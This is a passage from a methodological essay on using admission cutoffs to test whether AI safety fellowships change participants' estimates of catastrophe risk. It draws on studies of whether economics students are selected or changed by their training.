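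Asking people a year later how they felt about the decision would help a little, though memories of disappointment are unreliable. A short survey after the decision but before the programme begins would be better, because teaching can't explain a difference found then. If fellows were already 1 point higher than rejected applicants in that survey and 4 points higher a year later, the programme might account for the other 3 points. The early difference could come from fellows' pride at getting in as well as rejected applicants' disappointment. Either feeling may fade within the year, and subtracting the full point would then be too much.

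### Why researchers should keep people who join later

The comparison group should include near-miss applicants who later join a programme. Limiting it to people who never took part would lose much of the similarity between admitted and rejected applicants that the cutoff provides.

Suppose 40 of the 100 applicants just below the cutoff are especially keen. A year later, without any programme, their average estimate would be 31% and the other 60 would average 21%, so the whole group would average 25%. The 100 applicants just above the cutoff include the same mix of keen and less keen people. They take part in the programme, which raises their average estimate by 3 percentage points, to 28%.

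Now suppose the 40 keen near-miss applicants all get into a similar programme elsewhere. If researchers drop them, the remaining 60 average 21%, and the programme appears to have raised estimates by 7 points. The comparison would show a 4-point difference even if the programme had no effect, because the fellows still include 40 equally keen people who would have gone elsewhere if rejected. Researchers can't drop those fellows too, because nobody knows who they are.

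Keeping everyone in the comparison gives a better answer. If the other programme also raises estimates by 3 points, the near-miss applicants average 26.2%, which is 1.8 points below the fellows. Participation in either programme jumps by 60 percentage points at the cutoff, so dividing 1.8 by 0.6 recovers the 3-point effect. If the programmes have different effects, researchers can still report the 1.8 points as the effect of a place, given what rejected applicants went on to do.

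Dropping people could bias the results even after adjusting for baselines. Two applicants who both gave an estimate of 20% in September may differ in how much they want to work in the field, and the one who keeps applying may also be the one whose estimate was about to rise. Fellows who quit in the first week should also get every later survey, because the near-miss applicants include people who would have quit just as quickly.

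## What a difference at the cutoff would mean

A study with enough applicants and similar response rates on both sides of the cutoff could find a clear rise, a clear fall, or an effect close to zero with a narrow interval. In the invented programme from earlier, alumni average 35% a year after applying, 27 points above outsiders. Selection accounts for 21 of those points, and the other 6 arose after people applied.

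### A rise, a fall or almost nothing

Suppose taking part raises estimates at the cutoff by 5 points, with an interval from 2 to 8. This would mean the programme made borderline applicants more worried than they would otherwise have been, assuming the effect came from taking part and not from the offer of a place, as Conn and colleagues concluded about Teach For America. If the other fellows responded in the same way, alumni would have averaged 30% without the programme. That is still 22 points above the outsiders, so indoctrination could not explain most of the gap.

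If the estimated effect were a fall of 5 points, with an interval from −8 to −2, alumni would have averaged 40% without the programme. That would contradict the claim that the programme frightens people into agreeing with the field, at least near the cutoff. It would not show that the danger is smaller than applicants think. The fall may have happened because fellows saw safety methods work, or simply because they got used to the subject.

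An estimate of zero with an interval from −2 to 2 would make a large average effect unlikely. Nearly all of the gap would then come from selection and from changes that would have happened anyway, such as reactions to the news. Individual fellows might still have changed their minds. If the programme raised half the fellows' answers by 10 points and lowered the other half's by 10, the average would not change. Researchers can look for this in the spread of changes since baseline. If baseline and follow-up answers correlate at 0.7, the changes have a standard deviation of about 19 points, which these shifts would raise to about 22 among fellows.

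### Were economics students selected or changed?

Researchers have also tried to separate selection from the effect of studying economics in economics students, who on many measures are less generous and cooperative than other students. In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993), Frank, Gilovich and Regan had students play a game for real money. Each player earned more by defecting, whatever the other did, but both earned more if both cooperated than if both defected. In 267 games, economics majors defected 60.4% of the time and other students 38.8%. After adjusting for sex, year of study and the rules of the game, the difference was about 17 percentage points.

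Frank and colleagues then compared younger with older students, using only the games in which players could not promise to cooperate. The table gives the share of choices that were defections.

| | First two years | Last two years |
|---|---|---|
| Economics majors | 73.7% | 70.0% |
| Other students | 53.7% | 40.2% |

The gap in cooperation between economics majors and other students is 20 points among younger students and about 30 among older ones, which is consistent with an effect of training. The gap is larger among older students because those in other subjects were more cooperative than the younger ones, while economics majors hardly differed by age. Economics courses are responsible only if the majors would have become more cooperative without them. The younger and older students were also different people, and some of the least cooperative may have switched into economics during their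 studies.

In a second test, Frank and colleagues surveyed the same classes in September and December, asking students how likely they were to report a billing error in their favour or return a lost envelope containing $100. More students became less honest in an economics class that stressed the game described above than in one taught by a specialist in Maoist China's development, and an astronomy class showed the smallest shift in that direction. This is closer to a before-and-after study with a comparison group, though students chose their own classes. Frank and colleagues call the evidence that training has an effect "clearly less compelling" than the evidence that economics students differ.

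*Selection or indoctrination* (Bauman and Rose, 2011) tracked real donations by the same students over time. Whenever University of Washington students registered for classes between 1999 and 2002, the university asked whether they wanted to give $3 to WashPIRG, a left-leaning activist group, and $3 to Affordable Tuition Now, which lobbied on tuition and financial aid. The data covered 8,743 students (Bauman, 2011, *The Dismal Education*). In a given quarter, about 5% of economics majors gave to WashPIRG, compared with 8% of other arts and sciences majors. For Affordable Tuition Now, the figures were 10% and almost 15%.

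Economics classes had no significant effect on later giving by economics majors, but they reduced it among students with other majors. Selection therefore seems to explain why the economics majors gave less, although the result doesn't rule out a small effect of the classes on them. If AI safety programmes work the same way, a fellowship full of committed applicants could show no effect while an introductory course shows a large one.

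Later studies disagree about whether studying economics changes students' views. *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?* (Girardi, 2024) describes a survey of 207 students at the start and end of a semester, some in four microeconomics courses and the rest in a nutrition course. The economics students began much more favourable to markets and slightly less generous, but the two groups then changed by similar amounts. Fischer, Kauder and colleagues (2016) found that economics students were about 6 percentage points more likely to support free-market policies by graduation than in their first year. *Changing Minds* (Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer, 2025) compared about 300,000 American students' political views at entry and graduation. It found that, after adjusting for initial views and intended majors, studying economics or business instead of natural science moved students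 0.14 standard deviations to the right.

The length of study may explain part of the disagreement, since four years of courses can have more effect than one semester. A ten-week fellowship is closer in length to a semester. Political opinions may also be easier to change than generosity, and an estimate of the chance of catastrophe is more like an opinion.

### Learning or bias?

Even if economics classes reduce donations, students may have good reasons for giving less. The economist Steven Landsburg objected that someone who refuses to fund a campaign for lower tuition fees could be thinking of taxpayers. In Stand-Up Economist's *are economists selfish a lit review*, Bauman finds this implausible but agrees that he and Rose did not prove that economics students are more selfish. In Stand-Up Economist's *discuss my ny times op ed here*, he quotes a passage from their article in which he and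 Rose allowed that training might reduce gifts to WashPIRG because students "become more educated".

A rise in catastrophe estimates would be open to the same argument, and fellows could be learning and acquiring a bias at the same time. Suppose there are three good arguments that should each double the odds of catastrophe, and three equally good ones that should each halve them. Someone who starts at 10% should still be at 10% after hearing all six. If they heard only the three alarming ones and didn't allow for what the syllabus left out, they would finish at 47%. They would have learned three sound arguments and weighed each one correctly, but their estimate would be far too high given all six.

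There are at least four routes by which a programme could change people's answers, and researchers can look for signs of each.

| Route | Prediction | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments and evidence | People who learn more change more | A knowledge test at baseline and follow-up that includes the counterarguments |
| Agreement with peers and mentors | Fellows move towards the people around them, up or down | Mentors' and peers' own estimates, collected before the start |
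| A career stake in the risk being real | Estimates rise more when a job in the field is in prospect | Similar courses with and without job prospects |
| Learning what answer is expected | The effect shrinks when nobody can identify the respondent | Anonymous answers from a random half |

A knowledge test is weak evidence about whether the arguments changed people's beliefs, because people who are already becoming worried may study harder. Varying the content, as the two economics classes did by accident, would be a better test. A large course could give a random half of its discussion groups an extra session of sceptical reading. If those groups finished with lower estimates than the others, the reading probably made the difference, but some students might have responded to the hint that the organisers take sceptics seriously rather than to anything the sceptics wrote.

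The influence of mentors is easiest to see when they disagree. Suppose two fellows start at 20%, one with a mentor at 60% and the other with a mentor at 5%, and they finish at 28% and 17%. Each has moved a fifth of the way towards their mentor. A shared syllabus would not explain why they moved in opposite directions, but the first mentor may have passed on more alarming arguments as well as a higher estimate. Fellows also choose their mentors, and may choose ones they were already coming to agree with. A course could prevent this by assigning people to facilitators at random, as Yale Law School does with its first-term classes.

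Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer tested some of these routes among students. Changes in peers' political views explained at most 10% of a major's effect. Humanities and social science students moved further left in departments with more left-leaning staff, and the researchers conclude that teaching is the main cause. However, teaching could change students' views through its arguments or through their respect for the teacher. Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer also note that other researchers have found peer effects among students who live together. A fellowship cohort that spends ten weeks in one city may be more like a hall of residence than a lecture course.

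In *Manufacturing ‘Economics’ Minds*, Javdani and Chang (2025) tested respect for authority by showing 2,735 economics students statements on economic issues and randomly changing or removing the source. Agreement fell when a statement lost its mainstream source, according to IZA, the institute that published the paper, although 67% of the students said they judged arguments only on their substance. Researchers could similarly show applicants an argument about AI risk with or without the name of a well-known safety researcher. If the name raised agreement more among fellows than among near-miss applicants, the programme would have taught fellows whom to trust. That trust may be reasonable, since a mentor who has worked on AI for ten years may know more than they can explain during a short programme.

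If MATS ranks fellows who apply for its funded extension, researchers could study the effect of career stakes by comparing those who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it. Both groups have had the same ten weeks of teaching, but the funded fellows have much better prospects in the field. Comparing MATS with a BlueDot course would be nearly useless for this purpose, because the two differ in much more than job prospects. The extension also brings more mentoring, which could itself change beliefs, so researchers would have to survey both groups soon after the decision. Any effect could go in either direction, because a fellow whose career depends on the danger being real has a reason to believe in it, while one who is developing a safety method has a reason to believe the method will work.

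A familiar problem in surveys is that people give the answers they think are expected. *Large Effects of Small Cues* describes experiments in which changing how people perceived the context altered their choices between profits and workers' welfare. Applicants may adjust their baseline answers to get in, and fellows may keep doing so afterwards out of habit or loyalty. Researchers could send one anonymous link to a random half of the people just above the cutoff and another to a random half of those just below it. They would know each group's average without knowing who had answered, but they couldn't link the answers to baselines. If the effect were 5 points among named respondents and 1 point among anonymous ones, most of it would probably reflect what people were willing to say under their own names. A large effect among anonymous respondents would be less informative, because someone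 who has repeated a number for ten weeks may repeat it anonymously without having thought much about it.

Behaviour can sometimes settle such doubts. In *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?*, Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996) left addressed envelopes of cash in classrooms and concluded that economics students are more cooperative than their survey answers and play in games suggest. No behaviour tests a belief about extinction as clearly. Someone who gives up a good salary to work on AI safety may be worried, but may also enjoy the research.

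The routes also affect one another. A fellow may take an argument seriously because a mentor does, apply for a job because of the argument, and then have a stake in the argument being right. So there may be no correct way to divide a 5-point effect among the routes.

### Borderline and outstanding fellows

Like the ML4Good evaluator, another critic objected that a cutoff study leaves out a programme's best participants, and suggested that a single person in a cohort of 60 might contribute about half of its impact. The audit's author replied that such people are the most likely to enter the field without a fellowship, so a programme may make its largest difference near the cutoff. On this view, the comparison helps a funder decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but is less useful for deciding whether the programme should exist.

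Both sides are talking about careers, in which one person can achieve as much as dozens of others. A fellow's estimate of the chance of catastrophe can't exceed 100%, so no single fellow can dominate the average like this. If one fellow in 60 goes from 10% to 90%, the cohort's average rises by only 1.3 percentage points. The critics' point still matters to anyone interested in the field's influence, because a fellow who later runs a large organisation will spread their beliefs further than most.

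The author's reply applies rather better to beliefs. Applicants who would have entered the field without a fellowship would also have met the field's arguments without one, so a fellowship may change their estimates less. But a strong applicant the programme rejected might instead join an AI company and hear more reassuring arguments there, which would make the fellowship's effect larger.

The slopes on the two sides of the cutoff are weak evidence about which is right. In the equation with separate slopes, *d* is how much the gap between the lines changes with each extra mark. Suppose everyone above the cutoff takes part and nobody below it does. If the effect is 5 points at the cutoff and *d* is −0.2, the lines imply an effect of 3 points for someone 10 marks above it. This estimate extends the line for rejected applicants into a range where there are none, so it is a poor guide to the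 effect on fellows with the highest marks.

### Questions the cutoff can't answer

The baseline survey shows how much more worried applicants are than outsiders, but not why they apply. Some of what looks like selection may be earlier persuasion. If someone takes a BlueDot course, becomes more worried and then applies to MATS, the course's effect shows up as self-selection at MATS. Bauman similarly suggests that economics majors may have "lost their innocence in high school". Every fellowship could find no effect of its own even though courses, books and friends had persuaded most of its applicants. The baseline question about prior exposure would help to trace this earlier persuasion, but only roughly.

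A comparison at the cutoff also doesn't measure the effect of people leaving the field. If half of 100 alumni put the risk at 40% and half put it at 10%, their average is 25%. If 10 of the more worried and 30 of the less worried then move to other work, the 60 who remain average 30%. A poll of people working in AI safety would show a rise of 5 points even if nobody changed their mind. The three-year follow-up could detect this if it recorded where people work and included those who had left.

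The design also cannot show whether anyone's estimate is correct. If there is no catastrophe by 2100, neither a 5% estimate nor a 50% estimate will have been proved wrong. Researchers could also ask both groups to forecast nearer events, such as how AI systems will perform on a particular test next year, and score the answers. A common score is the squared error, for which lower is better. A forecast of 80% for something that happens scores 0.04, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25. If fellows forecast better than near-miss applicants, the programme probably taught them something about AI, but they could still be wrong about extinction.
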